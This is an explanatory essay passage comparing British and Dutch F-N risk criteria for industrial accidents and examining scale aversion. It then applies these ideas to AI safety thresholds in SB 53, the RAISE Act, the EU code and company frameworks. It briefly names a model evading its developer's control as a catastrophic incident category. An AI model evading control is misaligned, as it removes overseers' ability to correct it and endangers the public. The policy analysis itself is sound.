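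The line's usefulness also depends on how reliably analysts can calculate the risks they compare with it. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues report in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that results for rare industrial accidents varied by orders of magnitude depending on the model and the engineers' judgement. The same plant could therefore pass or fail its permit assessment depending on who did the calculation. The government responded by prescribing a single model that left analysts little room for interpretation. This made results consistent between sites, but the model could still be wrong, and analysts had less opportunity to use what they knew about a particular plant.

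### What the 2024 Act did to the Dutch line

The Environment and Planning Act (*Omgevingswet*), in force since 1 January 2024, kept the individual limit but changed how authorities deal with group risk. They now work mainly with "attention areas", zones around a hazardous activity in which an accident could kill people indoors. Fires, explosions and toxic gas clouds have separate areas.

The boundaries depend on physical effects, with thresholds given in *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet that NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety, published before the Act took effect. The fire area extends to where heat radiation falls to 10 kilowatts per square metre. The explosion area extends to where the pressure wave falls to 10 kilopascals, or to where heat radiation falls to 35 kilowatts per square metre if a tank of liquefied gas bursts and ignites. The toxic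 gas area extends as far as the concentration in the cloud could still kill people indoors, up to a maximum of 1.5 kilometres from the source in decisions on new buildings.

According to the same factsheet, the law no longer prescribes the calculated F-N curve, but an authority deciding on a permit must still take into account group risk, the probability that an accident kills ten or more people. It can do this by using attention areas, calculating the group risk itself, or asking the applicant to calculate it. This duty is much weaker than the one for individual risk, because the authority must observe the individual limit for houses but only has to consider group risk and reach its own judgement.

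The government made this change even though it considered the old risk-based policy successful. In a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Gezondheid en milieu* (2023), the responsible state secretary gave the policy part of the credit for the small number of major incidents. The main complaint was that group risk came up too late in planning. Consultants calculated a plan's F-N curve only after designers had finished the plan, when it was often too late to move a building. According to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, an evaluation had also found that the curve did not match how local politicians and residents thought about danger.

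The ministry gave a further reason in the explanatory note to its draft decree, *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026). Some useful measures do not change the calculated group risk. For example, architects can turn a building so that its escape routes lead away from the plant, and planners can provide good access roads for the emergency services. A council that only compared an F-N curve with a criterion line had no reason to pay for either. With attention areas, it can take such measures into account.

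But attention areas leave out most of the information in an F-N curve. An area has the same size whether ten people live in it or ten thousand. Planners use frequency only to exclude accidents that fall below a cut-off. In 2020, Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving gave this cut-off as one in a billion per year and noted that officials were still discussing whether to raise it to one in 100 million. Two accidents above the cut-off can produce the same area even if one is a thousand times more likely than the other. The new system is therefore better at prompting designers to protect a particular building than at showing how often a plant might kill a hundred people.

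Many authorities have kept the old line for that purpose. South Holland used to refer to national law for the orientation value but now sets it in its own rules, according to Provincie Zuid-Holland's comparison of its old and new policies, *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*. A municipal policy in the Gemeenteblad (2026), the official gazette for Dutch municipalities, likewise defines an orientation value against which officials test the calculated group risk. The line began as a national criterion, but its use now depends largely on the local authority's choice.

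### Comparing the two criteria

Comparing the British point with the Dutch line requires extending the point into a line. In its guidance for inspectors, the Health and Safety Executive did this by assuming a slope of −1, which gives the formula F(N) = 0.01 / N. It also placed the edge of the broadly acceptable region a hundred times lower. The difference between the British and Dutch slopes has a large effect on the limits.

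| Deaths, N | British limit | British broadly acceptable boundary | Dutch line | British limit ÷ Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 |

All frequencies are per year. Only the British limit for 50 deaths appears in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, and the other British figures follow from the assumptions in the guidance.

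At 10 deaths, the Dutch line meets the boundary of the British broadly acceptable region, just as the Dutch limit for individual risk matches the British boundary for individual risk. For accidents with more than 10 deaths, the Dutch line is stricter than either British line. At 1,000 deaths, the frequency it allows is a hundred times lower than the one at which British inspectors would have stopped asking for further reductions.

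Whether the invented plant passes depends on whether the regulator uses a point or a line. Its only accident with 50 or more deaths is the gas cloud, which happens once in 10,000 years, so the plant meets the published British criterion by a factor of two. It fails the extended British line because the cloud kills 200 people and the limit for 200 deaths is once in 20,000 years. The tank rupture also fails that line. The gas cloud is 4,000 times more frequent than the Dutch line allows.

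Ale compared land use in the two countries and found that they differed less in practice than in their numerical limits. This was probably partly because Dutch councils could approve risks above their line, and because the British had to keep reducing risks even when they were already below the limit.

The comparison also depends on what each limit applies to. Jongejan explains that in 1996 the Netherlands introduced an interim line of 0.01 / N² for each kilometre of a route used to transport dangerous goods. HSE's criterion treats a whole railway line as one activity. At 50 deaths, the Dutch line permits one accident per kilometre in 250,000 years. If every kilometre of a 50-kilometre railway were at this limit, the whole route would have one such accident in 5,000 years, which is the British limit. On a longer railway, the Dutch limit would be more lenient than the British one.

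Some parts of the Netherlands have an estimated flood risk far above the Dutch limit for chemical plants. Jonkman and colleagues made preliminary estimates of the risk in Dutch dike rings, which are areas enclosed by dikes or high ground. For each area, they calculated the value of C at which the flood risk would just meet a limit of C / N². In the eight areas with the highest risk, C was between 27 and 150. The limit for a chemical plant sets C at 0.001, so these areas exceeded it by a factor of 27,000 to 150,000. IJsselmonde, near Rotterdam, had the highest value, with an estimated flood probability of 1 in 4,000 per year and 1,341 expected deaths in a flood. For that many deaths, the industrial limit would permit one accident in 1.8 billion years.

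This supports HSE's warning about applying a criterion to a different kind of hazard. If the Dutch government had applied the industrial line to floods, it would have had to make some of the best-protected land in the world many thousands of times safer. That is not evidence that the Dutch were careless about floods, because the sea, unlike a plant, was already there, a dike ring can contain far more people than the surroundings of a plant, and the government had set the height of the dikes largely by comparing the cost of raising them with the damage they would prevent.

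Limits vary more widely once other countries are included. A survey by Ehrhart and colleagues found limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. The Dutch limit of one in a billion is within this range. The British figure of one in 100,000 is an extension, since HSE published no limit for 1,000 deaths. It is ten times the most lenient limit in the survey, which is a reason to be careful with it. If a thousand sites were each exactly at the survey's most lenient limit, a country could expect one such accident every 1,000 years. At the strictest limit, it could expect one every 100 million years.

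## Whether larger accidents should face disproportionately stricter limits

The gap between the British and Dutch limits widens as deaths rise because the extended British line has a slope of −1 and the Dutch line has a slope of −2. Engineers can estimate how often a plant will kill a hundred people at once, but how much worse this is than a hundred separate deaths is an ethical judgement. Anyone who chooses a slope makes that judgement, even if they think of it as a technical detail.

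Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that a single possible accident has the same expected number of deaths per year anywhere on a line of slope −1. On the British line, this number is 0.01 whether the accident kills 10 people or 1,000. On the Dutch line, it falls from 0.0001 for an accident that kills 10 people to 0.000001 for one that kills 1,000, so the Dutch line gives a death in the larger accident a hundred times as much weight as a death in the smaller one.

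Scale aversion is the preference behind this extra weight. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines a scale-averse person as one who, given two risks with the same expected deaths, prefers the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. The paper's example is the American President and Vice President, who do not travel together. If each flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal crash and the two leaders share a plane, the country has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing both. If they fly separately, it has about a 1 in 500 chance of losing one of them, but only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of losing both. Expected deaths are 0.002 either way.

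### Reasons for a steeper line

A country has good reason to keep its two leaders apart, because losing both would do more than twice the damage of losing one. Supporters of slope −2 make a similar argument about communities, which Jongejan explains as the claim that larger accidents do disproportionately more damage to a community's ability to function socially and economically. A town that loses a hundred people over several decades can train new teachers and doctors and look after each bereaved family. If the hundred die in one night, the people who would have done this may be among the dead. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article about research on public attitudes, also raises the question of whether a hazard could wipe out an entire community or leave an area uninhabitable.

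Large accidents can also destroy trust. The Health and Safety Executive treated societal risk as one part of a wider "societal concern", which includes public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator. Dread matters too, and TU Delft cites public aversion to large death tolls as the reason for using a slope of −2.

These harms are real, but they probably do not grow with the square of the death toll. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that no function of the number of deaths adequately describes an accident's effect on society, partly because people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. A small accident may alarm people more than a large one if it reveals a fault that many other plants share. Disruption also depends on the size of the community. A hundred deaths would devastate a village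 but not a city of five million, yet a formula that contains only N gives the same result for both.

A steep line also has a practical advantage. It favours designs with less potential for accidents that kill many people, according to *Societal risk criteria*, a guide by the consultancy TÜV Rheinland. For example, a company might meet the Dutch line by storing less gas on its site, which limits how many people an accident can kill even if the engineers have badly underestimated how often tanks rupture.

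### Reasons for counting each death equally

The case for slope −1, or for using expected deaths alone, is that a person's death matters equally however many others die in the same accident. Suppose a regulator can afford one of two safety measures. One would prevent ten accidents that each kill one person, and the other would prevent a single accident that kills five. If the regulator scores each accident by the square of its death toll, the ten small accidents total 10 and the larger one scores 25. The regulator therefore prevents the larger one, and five more people die than if it had prevented the ten small ones.

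Dying together is not always worse than dying separately. Rheinberger and Treich quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined a family of four with a choice of four aircraft, one of which has an unknown defect. Each person's chance of survival is the same whether they fly together or apart, but if they fly together, they will almost certainly avoid a crash that leaves some of them mourning the others.

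Scale aversion can also conflict with fairness. Suppose one coin toss decides whether two people both live or both die, while another decides which one of them dies. The expected number of deaths is one in either case, but a scale-averse planner must prefer the second toss, in which someone is certain to die. A planner who looks only at the number of deaths would also see no difference between letting a coin pick the victim and having an official name the victim in advance. Only a limit on individual risk would rule out the official's choice.

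People who count each death equally can still account for social disruption by adding the harm from lost schools, abandoned land or a discredited regulator separately, in proportion to the evidence for each. This takes more work than choosing a slope, but it makes the assumptions visible.

Equal weighting is harder to accept for very large losses. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich also quote, compared three risks that each have 200 expected deaths: a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, a 50 percent chance of 400, and the certainty of 200. Sunstein would give priority to preventing the largest loss, about two thirds of the American population, because it would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. That judgement concerns the collapse of a country, so it gives little support to a steep line for accidents that kill between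 10 and 1,000 people. Whether human extinction would be worse in some further way is a separate question.

### Whether the public is scale-averse

Most surveys that ask people to choose between risks to other people's lives suggest that a steep line would not reflect what people want. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results, of which three show scale aversion, three are mixed and 13 show the opposite, a preference for the risk with the wider spread of possible death tolls. These findings conflict with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 statement that the public seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones.

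Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70 percent chose to reduce the accidents that kill one person, even though reducing the large accidents would have lowered expected deaths by 10 percent.

London Underground commissioned a more detailed study after a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) concluded that the possibility of large accidents gave no reason to value safety on the Underground more highly than safety on the roads. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013) describe the method in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*. In early 1994, researchers held 30 focus groups with passengers who also travelled by car, and each person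 answered the main questions individually. Of 222 respondents, 20 percent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67 percent disagreed. The researchers then offered a choice between two schemes that would each prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years. Forty-six percent preferred to prevent small accidents, 23 percent preferred to prevent large ones, and 31 percent thought the schemes equally good.

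To measure the strength of these preferences, the researchers asked how many deaths in small accidents a scheme would have to prevent to match the scheme for large accidents. On average, respondents valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as highly as in a small one. The researchers later averaged the answers differently, which lowered the ratio to 0.79. One reason the ratio was not higher is that respondents doubted whether money could prevent large accidents, because the causes seemed unique and unpredictable. Since this doubt is about whether safety measures work, the answers may understate how much people cared about large accidents.

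The list of 19 results also overstates how much people prefer large accidents to small ones. Rheinberger and Treich report that 67 percent of the Underground respondents thought separate accidents were worse. But those respondents said only that the single accident was not worse, as anyone who counts each death equally would.

Another entry in the list is mainly about fairness. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to share a scarce serum among 100 islanders who might catch a fatal disease. With equal doses, everyone would have a 10 percent chance of dying. If the northern half received all the serum, northerners would have a 5 percent chance and southerners 15 percent. Ten deaths are expected either way, and all but one person chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as a preference for the more catastrophic option, because equal doses make the death toll slightly more variable.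 But the standard deviation is 3.0 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference too small to notice. When Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer, people's answers almost perfectly matched their choices.

The wording of a question can reverse which option most people choose. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent of respondents when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but by only 22 percent when the same outcomes were described as deaths. When Druckman later described both the lives saved and the deaths, 43 percent chose the certain option.

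Some evidence suggests slight scale aversion. In 2006, British researchers surveyed 1,033 people face to face and another 1,957 online. Respondents valued preventing a passenger's death in a large train collision 1.18 times as highly as preventing one in an accident that killed a single passenger. The ratio for a large fire in a tunnel was 1.11. If the collision killed ten people, a ratio of 1.18 would correspond to a slope of about −1.07, whereas a slope of −2 would require a ratio of 10.

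Officials and safety experts have tended to be more inclined than the public to give deaths in large accidents extra weight. From 1994, British Rail valued preventing a death at £2 million if the hazard threatened many people who had little control over it, which was 2.8 times the figure for roads. It based the extra weight on the judgement of experienced decision-makers. The rail industry abandoned the higher value in 2003, after further surveys had found little public support for it. In a study shortly before the 1999 collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people, 20 percent of respondents thought the possibility of large accidents was a reason to put rail safety before road safety. After the collision, the figure was still only 23 percent.

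Hubert and colleagues found strong scale aversion among 22 senior French officials. They were responsible for local safety, so they may have considered the political consequences of a disaster as well as the deaths. In a Swedish study, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death. Public administrators were divided, with about 40 percent favouring the prevention of large accidents, 40 percent favouring the prevention of small ones and the rest having no preference.

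Dread of a hazard is distinct from aversion to the scale of an accident. *Is Transport Safety More Valuable in the Air?* (2004) reports that people would pay more than twice as much for the same reduction in risk when flying as when taking a taxi, largely because many of them suffer more mentally on a flight. Itaoka and colleagues found scale aversion when they asked about nuclear accidents, but Rheinberger found the opposite for road accidents. Choices in the road study implied that society should weight an accident by the number of deaths to the power of 0.84, so that six deaths at once would count as about 4.5 separate ones. If officials want to take dread into account, these results favour giving extra weight to particular hazards, such as nuclear power, over using a steeper F-N line for all hazards.

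The surveys therefore give little support to the claim that the public wants a slope of −2, and they are much weaker evidence of what the slope should be. People may underrate large losses because they cannot imagine them, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing, and a regulator has no duty to copy that mistake. Most of the questions also concerned fewer than 1,000 deaths, so we can infer little from the answers about how people would weigh an event that killed millions.

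### British expected deaths and Dutch floods

British inspectors moved away from scale aversion in their assessments of chemical sites. The Health and Safety Executive's quick methods calculated both expected deaths and a "risk integral", a total that can give extra weight to larger accidents. The choice of measure can change which accident matters most. In the invented plant from the first section, the gas cloud accounts for 29 percent of expected deaths, but it accounts for 89 percent of the total if the engineers square the number of deaths in each accident before multiplying by its frequency.

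In its guidance on chemical hazards, since withdrawn, the Executive told inspectors to base their judgements on expected deaths, because recent research had questioned formulas that give larger accidents disproportionate weight. It set the boundary of the highest region at 75,000 but gave no units. If the figure means deaths per million years, it equals 0.075 deaths per year, the expected total for a plant whose curve follows F = 0.01/N from one death to 1,000.

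For a plant with only one serious accident, this boundary is much more lenient than the published criterion. An accident that killed 50 people would reach 0.075 expected deaths per year if it happened about once in 670 years, but the 2001 limit is once in 5,000 years. Inspectors who used only expected deaths could therefore have missed a plant that exceeded the limit by a factor of seven.

The Dutch government was inconsistent in a different way. Jongejan noted in 2008 that it applied a line with slope −2 to factories but valued each death equally when it calculated how much to spend on flood defences. If one death costs €1 million, then 100 deaths cost €100 million when each death counts equally and €10 billion when the cost rises with the square of the number of deaths.

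The quadratic rule greatly increases the expected cost of flood deaths. In the IJsselmonde dike ring, a flood has a probability of 1 in 4,000 per year and would be expected to kill 1,341 people. At €1 million per death, the expected cost is about €335,000 per year. Under the quadratic rule it is about €450 million, so deaths would dominate the calculation and the government could justify far more expensive dikes.

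Differences in the cost of safety can't fully explain this inconsistency. If dikes are more expensive to improve than gas tanks, the government has a reason to tolerate a higher flood risk, but not to change how much worse it considers a hundred deaths than ten. Jongejan also considered the opposite solution, using expected deaths for factories. But expected deaths from rare accidents are usually so low that they would have little effect on decisions, and Jongejan doubted they would capture the anxiety large accidents cause.

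### The logical objection to criterion lines

Whatever slope a regulator chooses, the F-N test itself is open to objection. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. Merging two systems causes one such problem, and there are simpler cases on the British line, F = 0.01/N.

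Suppose a plant has one possible accident, which kills 50 people and happens with a frequency of 0.00021 per year. The limit for 50 deaths is 0.0002, so the plant fails by 5 percent. Its expected deaths are 50 × 0.00021 = 0.0105 per year. Another plant can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve follows the line exactly. This plant passes, but its expected deaths per year are

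0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000) ≈ 0.075

The regulator would therefore reject the plant with one possible accident and accept a plant that kills seven times as many people on average, because the test depends only on a curve's highest point relative to the line.

The inconsistency is clearer in an example where a company tosses a coin to decide which of two designs to build. One design has a single possible accident, which kills 50 people and has a frequency of 0.0003 per year. The other has a single possible accident that kills 500, with a frequency of 0.00003 per year. Before the toss, the frequency of each accident is half as high, because the company has only a 50 percent chance of building the design that can cause it.

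| Proposal | F(50) | F(500) | Expected deaths per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | | |
| 50-death design | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.015 | Fails |
| 500-death design | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.015 | Fails |
| Coin toss between them | 0.000165 | 0.000015 | 0.015 | Passes |

The regulator would approve a coin toss between the two designs, even though it would reject either one on its own. All three proposals have the same expected deaths, so a limit on expected deaths would treat them alike.

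No company is likely to choose a design this way, but scientific uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose the engineers of a single plant think two models of its worst accident are equally plausible. One model predicts 50 deaths with a frequency of 0.0003 per year, and the other predicts 500 deaths with a frequency of 0.00003 per year. The plant fails the criterion under either model but passes if the engineers average the two curves.

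Evans and Verlander recommended minimising expected harm instead, which avoids the inconsistency however the regulator scores the harm from each accident. The regulator multiplies each accident's harm score by its frequency and adds up the results. If the score is proportional to the number of deaths, the total is proportional to expected deaths per year. If it is proportional to the square of the number of deaths, larger accidents receive extra weight, so the objection is compatible with scale aversion.

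This method also allows trade-offs that a criterion line forbids. In an example adapted from Jongejan, a plant has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills 100. Multiplying each frequency by the square of the deaths gives 1 for each accident. If the company eliminated the larger accident, it could double the frequency of the smaller one to 1 in 50 without increasing the total. But if the plant's curve already touched a criterion line at 10 deaths, eliminating the larger accident would let the company raise the frequency of the smaller one only from 0.01 to 0.0101 a year, whatever other safety improvements it made.

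### Lines as guides to scrutiny

Jongejan thinks it may be impossible to derive F-N lines from a consistent theory of decisions, but still considers them useful for roughly balancing risks against other interests. A regulator needs some way to notice that large accidents are becoming too frequent, and a full analysis of costs and benefits takes time and money. TÜV Rheinland also concedes that the lines have drawbacks but considers them helpful in context, because they clearly show how the frequency of accidents relates to their size.

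Rheinberger and Treich are more critical and ask how limits with no theoretical foundation can be a sound basis for regulation. They describe a two-step procedure in which regulators first discard every option that fails the limit, then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. An error in the first step can therefore remove the best option before anyone calculates its benefits.

The objection is weaker if the line only determines how closely inspectors examine a plant, which is how the British regulator mainly used it. An inspector would examine both plants in the first case closely, because one is 5 percent above the line and the other touches it at every number of deaths up to 1,000. In the case of the two models, the inspector could ask to see the separate curves that the engineers averaged, and would find that the plant failed under both.

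## What AI laws and company policies set as limits

None of the main AI laws and company policies contains a criterion line. The AI rules that give a number of deaths leave out the frequency, unlike the British limit of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years. Many company policies give neither a number of deaths nor a frequency, because they restrict what a model can do instead of how much harm it may cause.

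### Compute, capability, severity and risk

Rules for frontier AI use several kinds of threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares compute, capability and risk thresholds and argues that each serves a different purpose.

A compute threshold is a cutoff for the amount of calculation used to train a model. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it before training starts, but it is a very rough guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that need a closer look.

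A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. Developers can test for an ability more directly than they can measure the danger it poses, which also depends on how many people want such a weapon, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared.

A risk threshold, such as the British criterion, limits the likelihood and severity of harm together. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model must not add more than a stated number of percentage points to the chance of cybercriminals causing a stated amount of damage.

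Legislators have also used severity thresholds, which specify an amount of harm but not a frequency. On an F-N graph, a severity threshold is a vertical line that separates the accidents that count from those that don't. A hazard's curve can cross that line at any frequency. Compute and capability thresholds can't be drawn on the graph without a separate estimate of how often a model above the threshold would kill people.

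### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies make this estimate when they choose their capability thresholds. The company or its regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model of the steps by which an AI model's abilities could lead to deaths, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high.

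As a hypothetical example, suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add at most 1 in 5,000 per year to the frequency of chemical or biological attacks that kill 50 or more people. Suppose also that analysts estimate that 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The existing frequency is then 20 × 0.00001 = 0.0002 per year, or once in 5,000 years. A model that doubled every group's chance would add another 0.0002 per year, which is the whole allowance, so the capability threshold should be slightly below that level.

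Safeguards would allow a more capable model. If they stopped nine in ten groups from getting any useful help, only two groups would benefit, and the model could raise each group's chance of success to 11 in 100,000 before reaching the limit. But if the number of groups grew to 200 and there were no safeguards, a model that doubled each group's chance would add 0.002 per year, ten times the allowance. A company that tests only its models would not notice the change, because the model's abilities are the same as in the first case.

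Deciding the acceptable risk in advance also lets a company use the same limit for biology and cyberattacks, which makes it less likely to spend heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. The company can't wait for the estimate and then declare the result acceptable, but it does have a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate how much a model helps with each step of a biological attack: conceiving the weapon, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. This should make it harder for any one assessor to skew the overall estimate.

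Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not settle them alone, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. A company that exceeded a threshold might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. The company could also keep a capability threshold that seemed too lenient given the risk estimate, if it had good reason to distrust that estimate.

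British inspectors also used their criterion mainly as a guide, but they worked for the state. A company that may overrule an inconvenient estimate of its own risk can deceive itself much more easily, which supports the paper's argument that regulators are the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds.

### Fifty deaths in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

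The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The full text, which an online archive of AI legislation reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits this to three kinds of incident:

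- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The British criterion also uses the number 50, but this is probably a coincidence, because an earlier draft of the bill set the figure at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Californian threshold is also lower than the British one in most cases because it counts serious injuries, so an incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet it.

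California's law sets an N of 50 but no F. It requires a risk to be "material" without giving a probability, so one developer could count a risk as material at a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million. Large developers define their own thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't forbid them to release a model that exceeds those thresholds. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The figure of 50 therefore mainly determines what companies must assess and disclose.

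SB 53's single-incident requirement resembles the way an F-N curve counts accidents. If a model contributed to 1,000 deaths in 1,000 separate incidents, none would be catastrophic under this definition. Industrial regulators limit individual risk to address harm that is spread out in this way, but SB 53 has no numerical equivalent.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the original threshold as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopts California's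 definition, which gives no frequency. It adds that a fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so a stock market panic could not trigger the $1 billion threshold.

### The European code and company policies

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could base the thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, and most chose capabilities.

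The European Union similarly lets companies choose which levels of risk are acceptable. The AI Act calls for measures that account for both the severity and the probability of a risk, and a company can demonstrate compliance by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories must divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers and explain which tiers they consider acceptable. They define the tiers by capability and may add estimates of risk, but the code does not specify a death toll or a frequency.

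OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. This definition sets a number of casualties (N) but no frequency (F), and the number is much higher than California's. An accident that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but would fall short of OpenAI's definition. In practice, OpenAI decides which safeguards a model needs by its capabilities, which it ranks as "High" or "Critical". One threshold for AI self-improvement is unusually precise. A model reaches it by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining this for several months. This threshold measures the speed of research, not how many people might die.

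xAI sets its misuse threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It has no equivalent threshold for loss of control.

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, matched capability levels with required safeguards. The company also promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, it dropped its promise of a unilateral pause. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, provides for published risk reports and external review.

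Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests for these thresholds would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

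Mythos 5.2 also illustrates the difference between capability and risk. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. Because the two products have different users and safeguards, their F-N curves could be far apart despite their shared abilities.

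| Rule | Kind of threshold | N | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| British criterion for chemical sites | Risk | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| California's SB 53 | Severity | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Severity | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | None |
| EU code of practice | Tiers chosen by each company, mainly by capability | None | None |
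| OpenAI | Severity and capability | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | None |
| xAI | Severity, for misuse | More than 100 deaths | None |
| Anthropic's biology thresholds | Capability | None | None |

The severity thresholds in the table have no upper end, so an incident that kills 51 people and one that kills 8.3 billion belong to the same legal category. Risk matrices, which sort hazards into bands of likelihood and severity, have the same problem if the top band is open. For example, a company might start its top band at a million deaths and tolerate any event in it up to a frequency of one in a billion per year. At that frequency, expected deaths would be 0.001 per year for an event that killed a million people and 8.3 per year for one that killed everyone. On the F-N graph, this rule is a flat line above a million deaths, which is far more lenient towards the largest events than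 even the British slope of −1. A separate limit for extinction would avoid this problem.

### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

The missing frequencies are one of many gaps in company policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the research organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8 percent.

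Scores for stating a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept, were lower still. Meta scored 22 percent, OpenAI 16 percent and xAI 13 percent, and nearly all the others scored below 10 percent. Meta did best because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. No company stated a tolerance that combined severity with probability. Meta received the highest score on that criterion, 10 percent, for saying it hoped its policy would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits.

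Almost every company also scored zero for explaining how it chose its risk tolerance, or for seeking outside advice or public views on it. The British limit at least had a public precedent in Canvey Island.

The exact scores deserve some caution because the researchers chose the weights and scored what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. But the finding about probability doesn't depend on the weights, and anyone can check it by searching the policies for a frequency.

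Companies' failure to adopt good practice from elsewhere in the industry explains only part of their low scores for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing policy on every criterion. It would score 75 percent for governance, where companies can borrow from banks and nuclear operators, but only 39 percent for analysing and evaluating risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that most standards for managing AI risk date from before general-purpose models, so companies have had little to copy from those standards either.

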